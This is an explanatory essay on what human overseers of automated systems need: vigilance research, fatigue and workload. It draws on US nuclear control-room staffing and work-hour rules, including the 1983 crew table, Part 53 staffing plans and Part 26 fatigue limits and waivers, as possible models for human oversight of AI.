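# Staffing, rest and training rules in safety-critical control rooms as models for human oversight of AI

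## What watching an automated system demands of a person

Human oversight of an automated system means assigning a person to monitor a machine and intervene when it goes wrong. Nuclear plants, air traffic control centres and airlines have worked this way for decades. Their regulators set minimum legal standards for how many people must be present, how rested they must be, how much each may handle and how often they must prove their skill. Companies now give people similar jobs overseeing AI systems, such as supervising driverless vehicles remotely or approving actions proposed by AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Some lawmakers require such oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, makes it mandatory for high-risk AI systems, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). But most of these newer jobs are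 not covered by minimum standards like those in the older industries.

A legislature or company that relies on a person to catch a machine's errors must first work out what that person needs in practice to do it. This has to come before any moral question, because nobody can be obliged to do what no human being could do (the principle philosophers call "ought implies can").

### Three tasks and four kinds of rule

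An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an automated or AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. The job has three parts: detection (noticing that something is off), judgement (working out what it is and whether it calls for action) and intervention (acting in time). Gaube and colleagues give a slightly more detailed breakdown, as a list of preconditions. To monitor well, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and some useful action must still be feasible.

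Detection, judgement and intervention can each fail alone. Detection fails when the warning never reaches a screen, or when nobody is watching the screen it reaches. Judgement fails when the overseer sees the warning but misreads it, through lack of knowledge or sleep, or because the machine has been right so often that the overseer assumes it is right again. Intervention fails when the overseer lacks the permission, practice or time to act. Losses compound across the steps, even when no step looks especially weak. An overseer who detects 90% of failures, judges 90% of those correctly and acts in time on 90% of the remainder stops about 73% of all failures.

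Regulators of the older industries attack these failures with four kinds of rule:

- A staffing floor is a legal minimum number of qualified people who must be on duty for a system to operate. It addresses the emergency that needs more hands and eyes than the room contains.
- An hours limit is a cap on working time, or a minimum rest period, meant to prevent impairment by fatigue. It addresses the overseer who is present but too tired to be of use.
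- A workload limit is a cap on how much one person may handle at a time, such as aircraft, vehicles or decisions. It addresses the fault that slips by while the overseer is busy with something else.
- Recurrent qualification is training and testing that a person must repeat at fixed intervals to keep the right to do the job. It addresses skill that has faded for lack of use.

None of the four gives an overseer the authority to stop the machine or a display that shows the fault. Without those, even a rested, qualified and unhurried overseer can only watch. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do it.

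### The vigilance decrement

The best-known limit on detection is that people miss more signals the longer they watch. It was recognized during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reason to stay alert, but their detection still declined over time. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the alertness of tank crews, recounts the episode and much of the research that followed.

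Mackworth designed his apparatus to be dull. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second, and participants had to report the occasional skipped step. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one step in a hundred was a signal. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

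Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first 30 minutes, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Participants who took the break recovered fully. This decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them is called the vigilance decrement. The loss is modest, but it comes early enough to concern anyone drawing up a roster. Across many later studies, according to the National Academies, the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

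Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. Participants who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call did worse overall, but improved sharply when the caller rang after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth told others to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but the warning made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, concludes from Mackworth's work that interruptions, breaks and feedback help, while urging people to pay attention does not. The telephone call complicates this conclusion somewhat, since it both interrupted participants and urged them to try harder. Still, the result is discouraging for companies whose oversight plan relies only on telling staff to stay alert.

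*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists reports of the decrement from air traffic control, nuclear plant operation, power transmission control and baggage screening. However, Jerison (1959) found no decline in nine people who watched dials for two quiet hours. The psychologist P. A. Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a pointless vigil on someone. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reply that researchers have found similar declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But they also cite evidence that favours Hancock, in which people searching mammograms for cancer, where a miss could be fatal, showed no loss of sensitivity over time. The decrement therefore looks common but not universal, and high stakes may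 prevent it in some jobs. A regulator would need evidence from the particular job before relying on that.

### Why detection falls

Researchers still dispute the cause, and the remedies depend on it. Their main tool is signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a signal from the background from how willing the person is to report one. Let *H* be the share of signals that the person reports, *F* the share of harmless events that the person wrongly reports, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

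*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *d′* measures sensitivity and *c* the criterion, with a higher *c* meaning more reluctance to report. Suppose an overseer begins a shift by catching 84% of faults and raising false alarms on 2.3% of normal events, and ends it catching 69% and raising false alarms on 0.6%. Sensitivity is about 3 at both times. Only the criterion has moved, from 0.5 to 1.0. This overseer can tell a fault from a normal event as well as ever, and has become warier of saying so.

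Klein and Feltmate date the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion while J. Mackworth and Taylor (a different Mackworth) found a loss of sensitivity. Sixty years of further work have not settled it. A third possibility is that people glance away, daydream or doze. While they aren't looking, they produce neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

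Researchers disagree about why people's performance declines as they keep watch. Depletion theorists hold that watching uses up a limited stock of mental resources, which only rest restores. Their opponents hold that the stock stays constant and that attention drifts because the task offers so little reward. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested one theory against the other in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. In their first experiment, 595 students spent nine minutes pressing a key whenever a zero appeared among Ds and backward Ds. After every 90 trials there was a ten-second pause, during which about half of the students saw their accuracy for the block. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Seeing an accuracy score should not restore depleted resources, so this result counts against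 pure depletion.

This evidence is limited. Feedback helped in two of three experiments but not in the third, where the participants were students at a more selective university. Robison and colleagues suggest that more able students already keep track of their own performance, but they reached this explanation after seeing the result. The nine-minute task was also far shorter than a night shift. Breaks make sense under either theory, so planners can schedule them before the question is settled. It is still unclear whether feedback and more engaging work can replace some of the rest.

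### Fatigue from long days, short nights and the body clock

Limits on working hours address impairment that builds more slowly than the vigilance decrement. Acute fatigue grows within a single stretch of duty or wakefulness, and cumulative fatigue grows over several days of too little sleep. The body clock separately lowers alertness at night, even in someone who has slept enough.

On acute fatigue, the National Academies cite a simulated radar task in which participants detected all the targets after 6 hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours. Sleep loss seems to cause brief lapses in otherwise normal performance, probably microsleeps, which helps explain why a tired overseer can look fine to a supervisor walking past. Recovery can be quick. In one study, people returned to baseline after 4 hours of sleep when they had been awake for 40 hours, and after 8 hours of sleep when they had been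 awake for 64.

The evidence on cumulative fatigue is a little weaker. Several studies found that shortened sleep impairs detection. In a simulated workplace, people who alternated one-hour watches with data entry over three consecutive 12-hour days reported more drowsiness, strain and fatigue as the days went on, though these self-reports don't show how much they missed.

Time of day itself affects performance. Impairment from sleep loss is worse at night and peaks in the early morning. Moving a person's usual eight hours of sleep several hours earlier or later also reduces detection, even when they lose no sleep. A rule that limits only the number of hours worked would miss these effects, because it would treat a shift starting at nine in the morning the same as one starting at eleven at night.

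### Too little to do, and a machine that is usually right

Workload limits guard against overload but not against underload, or having too little to do, which is also dangerous. Watching is demanding even when there is little to do. People rate vigilance tasks near the top of a standard workload scale, mostly for mental demand and frustration, and their stress hormones rise. Hemmerich and colleagues describe accounts that distinguish active fatigue, caused by too much demand, from passive fatigue, caused by too little. One study found that performance declined markedly under both light and heavy mental load but not at a level in between, though later work has not always reproduced this result.

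A long quiet spell followed by a sudden rush of events may be harder to monitor than either alone. In an experiment that the National Academies describe, participants who switched abruptly from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected fewer signals than those who had the fast stream throughout. The chapter compares this switch to a nuclear plant after an abnormality, when scores of lights and warnings may come on and only a small percentage help with diagnosis. Other sudden increases in load, such as going from one watching task to two, did not have this effect, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

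Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it has usually been right. It can build over months of good performance, whereas the vigilance decrement sets in within a single watch. A break can reverse the decrement but leaves the overseer's trust in the system unchanged. Complacency is also partly reasonable. If a system errs once in 1,000 decisions and a proper check takes two minutes, an overseer who checks everything spends about 33 hours for each error found, so even a diligent overseer may start to skim. At one error in 10,000 decisions, the figure rises to about 333 hours, so the incentive to check weakens as the system improves.

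In vigilance experiments, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. People who first practise with rare signals also do worse later than those who practised with frequent ones, however common signals are afterwards. Employers can make the problem worse by setting productivity targets that, as Gaube and colleagues describe, reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. When the job is to approve one request after another, this decline in vigilance is called approval fatigue.

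### Bainbridge's argument

All of this concerns noticing the fault. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what happens next in a short paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. Bainbridge replied that designers make errors too, and that their errors can be a major source of operating trouble. She also observed, in a passage reproduced in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), that the operator still keeps every task the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for doing them, because designers gave that support little thought.

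Automation tends to take over the easy, routine work first, leaving the person to handle the abnormal cases. The person then needs knowledge and reasoning to diagnose the fault, and manual skill to steady the process by hand. Manual skill deteriorates without use. Bainbridge pointed to studies of process operators making a simple change of level, in which experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its new value with few actions, while inexperienced ones sent it swinging above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a few years may well have become more like the inexperienced operators. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time, which delays the overseer's response.

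### What training can fix

Training helps most with judgement and intervention. Regular practice maintains skills that would otherwise fade, and simulators let operators practise responding to rare failures that they would not encounter in years of uneventful duty. Both benefits justify recurrent qualification, and Bainbridge's argument strengthens the case for it as automation improves.

Training improves detection, but usually without stopping its decline as a task goes on. Robison and colleagues report that soldiers who practised spotting improvised explosive devices with feedback later outperformed soldiers who had practised without it, yet a vigilance decrement remained. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, several hundred practice trials did make detection automatic and eliminated the decrement. That presumably requires signals that recur in much the same form, which an overseer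 of a novel system cannot expect.

Training cannot make up for a lost night's sleep or prevent the early-morning dip in alertness. Those problems need rest, relief by a colleague or a different roster. Teaching overseers about their own biases may help somewhat with underload and complacency, but the job itself causes these problems, so changing it is more promising. Such changes include more active work between alarms, test faults so that overseers encounter faults more often, and prompt feedback on what they missed.

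In the experiments reviewed by the National Academies, adding a second overseer did not reliably improve detection. In some, teams detected more than lone monitors; in others they had no advantage, and in at least one they did worse. In another study, a partner's presence helped only when the partner could see how well the person was performing. If two people each missed 20% of faults independently, both would miss the same fault only 4% of the time. But two people who share a screen, a night shift and high trust in the machine will probably miss many of the same faults, so a minimum staffing rule adds less protection than the headcount suggests unless those on duty check each other's work.

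## Nuclear control rooms: how many licensed operators must be present

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors in the United States, sets the minimum number of licensed operators who must be on shift at a nuclear power plant. Its table bases the minimum on how many reactors the site has and how many are running. The NRC wrote the table after the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power, and has since had to work out when a plant may depart from it.

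### From Three Mile Island to the 1983 rule

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

Federal staffing rules at the time required one operator or senior operator at the controls, plus a senior operator either at the plant or readily available on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). A plant could therefore comply with only one licensed person in the building. After the accident, the NRC, the industry and other groups investigated and recommended changes to the number, qualifications and organization of plant staff. On July 11, 1983, the NRC published a rule,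 10 CFR 50.54(m), that set a minimum crew for every nuclear power plant. Plants had until January 1, 1984 to comply.

The operators at Three Mile Island were at their posts and knew that something was wrong, but they misdiagnosed the problem. A bigger crew would only partly address that failure, because extra people help mainly when they check one another. The rule's most useful change may therefore have been to put the senior operator in the control room instead of on call.

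### Who may do what, and where they must be

The rule depends on two kinds of licence, both issued under Title 10, Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An operator may work the controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away). A senior operator may work the controls and direct the operators. With narrow exceptions, nobody else may work the controls. Anyone adjusting other equipment that could affect reactivity or power needs the knowledge and consent of the licensed person at the controls.

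The Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* sets the minimum crew per shift. Each cell below lists the number of senior operators, then the number of operators. A reactor counts as running unless it is in cold shutdown or refueling.

| Reactors running | One reactor, one control room | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, three control rooms |
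|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5 (2 + 4 if both share a control room) | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

A plant with one running reactor therefore needs four licensed people on shift. Two running reactors need five people if they share a control room and seven if they have separate ones. Even a site with every reactor shut down needs one senior operator, plus one operator per reactor.

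While a reactor is running, the rule also requires a senior operator in the control room and another licensed person at the controls at all times. At a plant with one reactor, this means two of the four must stay in the control room, while the other two can be elsewhere on site. Whenever there is fuel in any reactor, a senior operator on site must be responsible for the whole plant.

When a plant loads or moves fuel in the core, a senior operator, or someone with a senior licence limited to fuel handling, must also supervise the work directly and may have no other duties. This in effect limits the supervisor's workload to one task. It is the only place in the rule where the NRC controls how much a person has to do as well as how many people are present.

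The rules require four people for one reactor, although two can cover the positions in the control room. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (2005) attributes the numbers to a "margin of safety" policy, under which a plant should have enough operators and senior operators to run safely, plus one more in case something happens to one of them. The policy is a sensible judgement about how a crew can fail, but it isn't a measured relationship between crew size and accidents.

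### Why four posts need about 21 people

A post that someone must fill around the clock needs several people behind it. There are 8,760 hours in a year. Assume that each person supplies about 1,660 hours on shift after leave and training. A 40-hour week all year would be 2,080 hours, so this assumption allows about ten and a half weeks away from the post. Then:

8,760 ÷ 1,660 ≈ 5.3 people per post

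4 posts × 5.3 ≈ 21 people

Annual hours per person vary from plant to plant, but anything from 1,500 to 1,800 gives a total of between 19 and 24 people. The NRC's general review standards provide a check on this estimate. Under them, a plant should employ at least enough licensed people for five shift rotations. For four posts that means 20 people, each covering 1,752 hours a year.

The difference between 20 and 21 people matters because, if each person supplies 1,660 hours a year, a staff of 20 falls 1,840 hours short and the plant has to fill the gap with overtime. The NRC's separate work-hour limits restrict how much overtime it can use. Without such limits, a company could meet a minimum staffing rule by keeping the same tired people on shift for longer.

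Companies care so much about a single post because removing one saves about five salaries. At a site with three running reactors in separate control rooms, the table requires ten posts, which take about 53 people to fill.

### How a plant may justify a smaller crew

The table fits the large water-cooled reactors that existed when the NRC wrote it. It covers sites with up to three reactors and control rooms that serve up to two. Some newer designs don't fit those limits, and some require less operator action. Passive safety features cool a reactor by gravity and natural circulation rather than by pumps, which gives the crew more time to act and to call for help. Other plants have automatic systems that can bring the reactor to a safe shutdown without human action.

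A company that wants a smaller crew than the table requires can apply for an exemption. It must convince the NRC that the public would be about as safe as with the required crew. The agency's guidance divides the review into eleven steps, roughly as follows.

Reviewers first establish what the company is asking for and what role people will play in running the plant. They then check that the company has analysed the conditions that would be hardest for the proposed crew and has learned from similar plants or other industries. Next they examine which functions the design gives to people and which to machines. The functions given to people should suit human strengths and avoid human limitations, which is close to what Bainbridge found missing from much automation.

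The company next does a task analysis, which breaks each function into specific tasks and identifies the information, controls and support that each requires. Reviewers look for tasks that take too long, overload someone, or need the same person or equipment at the same time as another task. They also consider how well the crew would understand the state of the plant (situation awareness).

Suppose operators have ten minutes after an event to complete four tasks lasting 3, 4, 5 and 2 minutes. One person would need 14 minutes, but two people could split the work into seven minutes each and have three minutes to spare. If the tasks lasting 4, 5 and 2 minutes have to be done one after another, however, they will take 11 minutes no matter how many people are on shift, so the plant would need a faster procedure or an automatic system.

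The company uses these results to define each job and to propose a number of qualified people for each operating condition. Reviewers may ask for more evidence, such as an analysis of how often people make errors in particular tasks. They then turn to validation, which the NRC calls the most important step, before making a final decision based on all the evidence.

Validation means testing whether the proposed crew can do the work. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, a contractor report from 2004, describes three methods: talking through events around a table, putting crews through simulated events, and modelling human performance on a computer. Unlike the other two methods, simulated events show how real people, displays and plant systems affect one another as an event unfolds, which a list of tasks can easily miss.

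Still, passing a simulator test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A crew that fails 14% of the time would handle 20 simulated events without a failure about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 events without a failure. The crew also knows it is being tested, so it expects trouble. A simulator is therefore good for testing whether people can diagnose and respond to a fault, but poor for testing whether they would notice one at four in the morning after months of quiet.

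The NRC asks reviewers in its guidance to consider some of these problems, including operators having a less active role, crews having to keep track of several reactors at once, and schedules having to limit fatigue with fewer people to share the shifts.

### The NuScale case

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which a single control room runs several small reactors. The plant's best-documented departure from normal staffing concerned the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew when an event goes beyond their procedures. In a 1985 policy statement, the NRC's commissioners had stressed that every plant should have engineering and accident assessment expertise on shift, either from a dedicated advisor or from a senior operator who also filled that role.

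The NRC's staff accepted NuScale's staffing plan, which had no dedicated advisor. According to the NRC's 2026 guidance, the staff reviewed the results of a control-room staffing test and a task analysis. They also considered the display design, the training program, and the presence of a second senior operator who could assist the control room supervisor. Finally, the plant relied less on operator action, and the crew would have ample time to seek help from outside the shift without putting safety functions at risk.

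These last two reasons seem the most important. If the reactors stay safe for long enough without help, it matters less whether the engineer is in the building. That argument would fail at a plant where the crew must reach the right diagnosis within minutes. So the decision supports smaller crews for designs that are slow to become dangerous, but it is weak evidence of how many reactors a crew can watch in general. The evidence also came from tests and analysis, because no NuScale plant was operating yet.

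### Part 53: approved plans instead of a table

Exemptions are an awkward way to license a whole generation of new designs, since each applicant has to explain why the normal rule shouldn't apply. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit different reactor technologies. The agency finished more than a year before its end-of-2027 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The new rule, 10 CFR Part 53, came into force on April 29, 2026 (NRC, 2026, notice of final rule). It is an alternative to the older licensing rules, and plants licensed under those rules still follow the table unless they hold an exemption. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the change as a way to customize licensed staffing based on analysis.

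Under Part 53, the company proposes a minimum crew in a staffing plan, and the NRC approves or rejects the plan together with the operating licence. Reviewers follow largely the same steps as for an exemption. *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to show different things depending on which of two classes its plant belongs to.

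A self-reliant-mitigation facility is a plant that meets the NRC's criteria for handling accidents without human help. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the safety case for such a plant doesn't rely on any human action to limit the consequences of an event. All other plants are interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities, where operators may have to act to keep the public safe.

For plants that depend on operator action, the company must show that the number, positions and qualifications of its proposed staff are sufficient to maintain the plant's safety functions in every mode of operation. It must support this with analyses of human performance. These plants keep individually licensed operators, with senior operators to supervise them.

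For self-reliant plants, the company uses "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. They may work the controls and direct one another's licensed activities. The staffing plan must provide enough of them to monitor every fueled reactor continually and ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. The operators have less to do, but the NRC still requires a human overseer, even where the safety case assumes that the overseer does nothing.

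Part 53 keeps several other features of the older regime. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires licensed operators in both classes to be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. Only licensed people may work the controls, and someone with no other duties must supervise changes to the core, except at plants that can refuel while running at power. Every plant must also arrange for engineering help in all conditions from someone who knows the plant and holds either a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. If that person is off site, reviewers look at how quickly they can answer a call.

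The new rule also covers what operators are shown and what they can approve. Plants must show operators directly whether relief valves are open or closed, which the crew at Three Mile Island needed to know. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when that is immediately necessary to protect the public, if a senior operator or generally licensed operator approves.

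In other respects, Part 53 relies less on people in the control room. Staffing plans can include portable devices for monitoring a reactor from outside the control room or off site. Plants may also let external signals adjust their output automatically to match electricity demand. Either a licensed operator or an automatic system must be able to refuse a dangerous request immediately.

The NRC's slides from February 2026, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), list more planned changes, including a Part 57 for microreactors and a revision of the operator licensing rules. In September the agency proposed a broader overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would also apply to existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The stated aims include removing outdated requirements and making regulation more flexible.

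### Fixed numbers or performance-based rules?

The 1983 table sets a fixed number of licensed operators, whereas Part 53's staffing provisions are performance-based, meaning that they set the result a company must show and let it choose how to achieve it.

The main advantage of a fixed number is that anyone, including an inspector or the crew, can check it by counting the people on shift. Judging a staffing plan takes specialists who understand task analysis and simulator trials, and even they will usually know less about the design than the company that wrote the plan. A fixed number is also harder to weaken. A manager under pressure to cut costs can look for a more optimistic analysis to justify a smaller crew in a staffing plan, but can't use one to go below a fixed minimum.

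Some evidence suggests that companies treat the legal minimum as a target. In the 1990s, Brookhaven National Laboratory studied shift staffing for the NRC. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, the technical specifications (the operating limits attached to a plant's licence) at every plant surveyed required exactly the legal minimum number of operators and senior operators. Brookhaven also found that companies had no systematic process for deciding how many people a particular site needed, although suitable methods existed.

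I read these findings as support for a legal minimum, because they suggest that few companies would have committed to more people than the law required. They don't show how many people were actually on shift, which may have been more than the minimum. But they also point to a drawback of fixed numbers, because once the NRC had set one, companies had less reason to ask whether it was right for their own plant.

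The case for performance-based rules rests on the differences between plants. The NRC acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that the table could require too many or too few operators at a plant licensed under Part 53. Understaffing gets less attention, but a plant whose design made the crew's work unusually demanding could meet the table's requirements and still have too few operators. According to the NRC's contractor report, research for the agency at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway concluded that staffing for advanced reactors should depend on the plant's automation, its division of work between people and machines, and its other operating characteristics, with tests of crew performance to confirm the number.

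The performance-based approach looks better for the new reactors because their designs vary so much, provided that the regulator has the expertise and independence to reject a weak plan. Once the NRC approves a staffing plan, the company must maintain the crew described in it until it has permanently shut the plant down and removed the fuel. Each plant therefore still has a minimum crew size that an inspector can check, but the number now comes from an analysis of that plant.

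Crews under Part 53 may lack a spare operator. The 1983 table includes one more operator than the work requires, whereas Part 53 requires a "sufficient" crew. If a company's analysis shows that three people are enough, it can propose three, leaving the NRC's reviewers to ask what happens when one of them falls ill.

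## Nuclear fatigue rules: limits on hours and the duty to check fitness

A minimum crew protects a plant only while the crew is awake. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut both reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. An inspector who only counted the licensed staff on shift could have missed the problem. The reactors stayed shut for about two years.

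The NRC had already recommended in 1982 that plants limit people to 16-hour shifts with at least 8 hours off in between, but it could not enforce the recommendation (Lochbaum, 2017, *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue*). Lochbaum directed nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group. The NRC's 1989 fitness-for-duty rules, 10 CFR Part 26, required plants to test workers for drugs and alcohol but set no limits on hours.

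Someone who has worked few hours that week can still fall asleep on a quiet night shift, so Peach Bottom doesn't prove that staff there worked too many hours. The direct push for limits came from concern about overtime. In March 1999 UCS reported that workers at one Midwestern plant had logged more than 50,000 overtime hours in a year, the equivalent of about 24 full-time jobs. That September Barry Quigley, a nuclear plant worker in Illinois, petitioned the NRC to cap work at 60 hours in one week and 108 in two.

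Lochbaum (2016), in *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, recalls that some of the resistance came from a society of reactor operators and an electrical workers' union, which feared that their members would lose overtime pay and take second jobs to replace it. Plant owners objected to Quigley's plan to cover everyone who had to take drug tests. They argued that a tired engineer might miscalculate the load on an emergency generator, but two colleagues would check the figure before anyone used it. The NRC accepted this argument and covered only people whose mistakes could do harm quickly, mainly operators, maintenance workers and security staff.

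The NRC proposed enforceable limits in August 2005 and adopted them on March 31, 2008, as Subpart I of Part 26. In an NRC (2011) transcript, the agency's chairman said the whole effort took more than a decade. Lochbaum notes that fatigue did not cause the Three Mile Island accident, so the NRC was acting on a risk rather than responding to a disaster. There is therefore no record of fatigue accidents against which to measure the rule's success.

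### The limits on hours

The eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets three ceilings:

- 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period
- 26 hours in any 48-hour period
- 72 hours in any 7-day period

Workers must also have a 10-hour break between shifts, or 8 hours when a crew is changing schedules, and a 34-hour break in any 9-day period.

The limits overlap because any one of them alone would still allow some excessive schedules. Suppose an operator works from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. on Monday, then returns at 9 a.m. on Tuesday for a 12-hour shift. The 16-hour day and the 10-hour break are both legal, but the two shifts total 28 hours of work in a 48-hour period, two more than the rule allows. The operator therefore has to leave at 7 p.m. on Tuesday instead of 9 p.m.

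Plants must also limit cumulative fatigue, either by giving workers a minimum number of days off or by holding them to an average of 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. An operator who alternates between six 12-hour shifts one week and three the next works 72 and then 36 hours, an average of exactly 54. A plant can use that roster indefinitely if it averages hours over two, four or six weeks. Over five weeks, the roster would break the limit half the time, because a period with three long weeks and two short ones averages 57.6 hours. Quigley's proposal would have banned the roster because it capped any single week at 60 hours, although its two-week cap also worked out at 54 hours a week.

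The weekly average also limits how few people a plant can employ. The four posts at a plant with one running reactor take 35,040 hours a year to fill. Someone averaging 54 hours a week works at most 2,808 hours a year, so the plant needs at least 13 people before it allows for leave or training. That is well below the 21 or so who would share the work at ordinary hours.

The rule is looser when a reactor is shut for refueling and repairs, when demand for overtime is highest. For the first 60 days, people working on the outage are exempt from the weekly average limit and the usual days-off requirements. Operators need only 3 days off in every 15, which permits twelve 12-hour shifts, or about 67 hours a week. Lochbaum objects to this concession, especially at sites where another reactor is still running. It applies only while people are working on the outage, which partly addresses his complaint.

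Most time at the plant counts as work, including meal breaks. Time spent handing over to the next shift is exempt. A rest period is exempt only if the worker has a reasonable chance to sleep and a suitable place to do it. But the count covers only work for the plant's operator, so it would exclude the second jobs that the unions predicted.

### Why the industry got an alternative to days off

The weekly average was not in the 2008 rule. The original version required days off, and the number depended on the worker's job and shift length. Multiplying out the remaining days gives the weekly hours that each requirement permits:

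| Shift length and job | Days off per week, on average | Hours per week this permits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, any job | 1 | 48 |
| 10 hours, any job | 2 | 50 |
| 12 hours, operators | 2.5 | 54 |
| 12 hours, maintenance workers | 2 | 60 |
| 12 hours, security officers | 3 | 48 |

In September 2010 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents plant owners, petitioned the NRC to replace these requirements. It argued that they were so complex and inflexible that they hindered safe practices, made workers' lives worse and clashed with union contracts. A month earlier, Erik Erb, a security officer at the Nine Mile Point plant, had also filed a petition, asking for fewer compulsory days off, with the support of 91 other officers.

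NEI wanted a 54-hour weekly average over a calendar quarter. The NRC's *Alternative to Minimum Days Off Requirements* (2011) instead limited the averaging period to six weeks and required it to move forward one week at a time. A 54-hour average allows 702 hours over a 13-week quarter, enough for nine 72-hour weeks in a row, but only 324 hours over six weeks, enough for four.

Moving the period forward each week also stops a plant from clustering long weeks where two periods meet. With fixed six-week blocks, a plant could schedule three 72-hour weeks at the end of one block and three more at the start of the next. If the other weeks were 36 hours long, each block would average 54 hours, but the worker would do six 72-hour weeks in a row. When the period moves forward weekly, one period contains all six long weeks, so the roster exceeds the limit.

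UCS supported the change, partly because it applied the same limit to everyone. Larry Lawson, a reactor operator, objected that it would ease the restrictions and increase fatigue. The table suggests that he was right about security officers on 12-hour shifts, who can work six more hours a week, but not about operators on the same shifts, whose limit is unchanged, or maintenance workers, whose limit is stricter. The NRC conceded that security staff could work longer, but expected the moving average to offset the extra fatigue. That is plausible, but the agency didn't offer a measurement of alertness to support it.

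The alternative took effect in August 2011. The NRC had deferred the petitions' other requests to a later rulemaking, which it abandoned in December 2015, according to its *Fitness-for-Duty Programs* (2015).

### Who can waive the limits

A strict limit on work hours could force a plant to send home the only person able to fix a dangerous fault. The NRC therefore lets plants waive the limits for a particular person, under conditions that its staff explain in *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*.

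First, an operations shift manager, a security shift manager or a senior site manager must decide that the waiver is needed to prevent or reduce a threat to safety or security. The plant should use waivers only in circumstances it could not reasonably have controlled, so a predictable shortage of staff doesn't qualify. A supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the worker passes the limit. If the worker is likely to become too tired during the extra hours, the plant must refuse the waiver or set conditions on the work.

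The waiver lasts only as long as the need for it. In one of the staff's examples, a security officer stays for a second shift under a waiver and a colleague comes in on a day off. If the plant stops needing one of the posts halfway through the shift, the officer on the waiver must be the one to go home.

Everyone who approves a waiver works for the company that wants the extra hours. The rule partly makes up for this by requiring each company to review, once a year, anyone who received more than one waiver or averaged more than 54 hours a week, and to use the records to judge whether it employs enough people. Repeated waivers can then reveal a staffing problem that managers might otherwise blame on bad luck.

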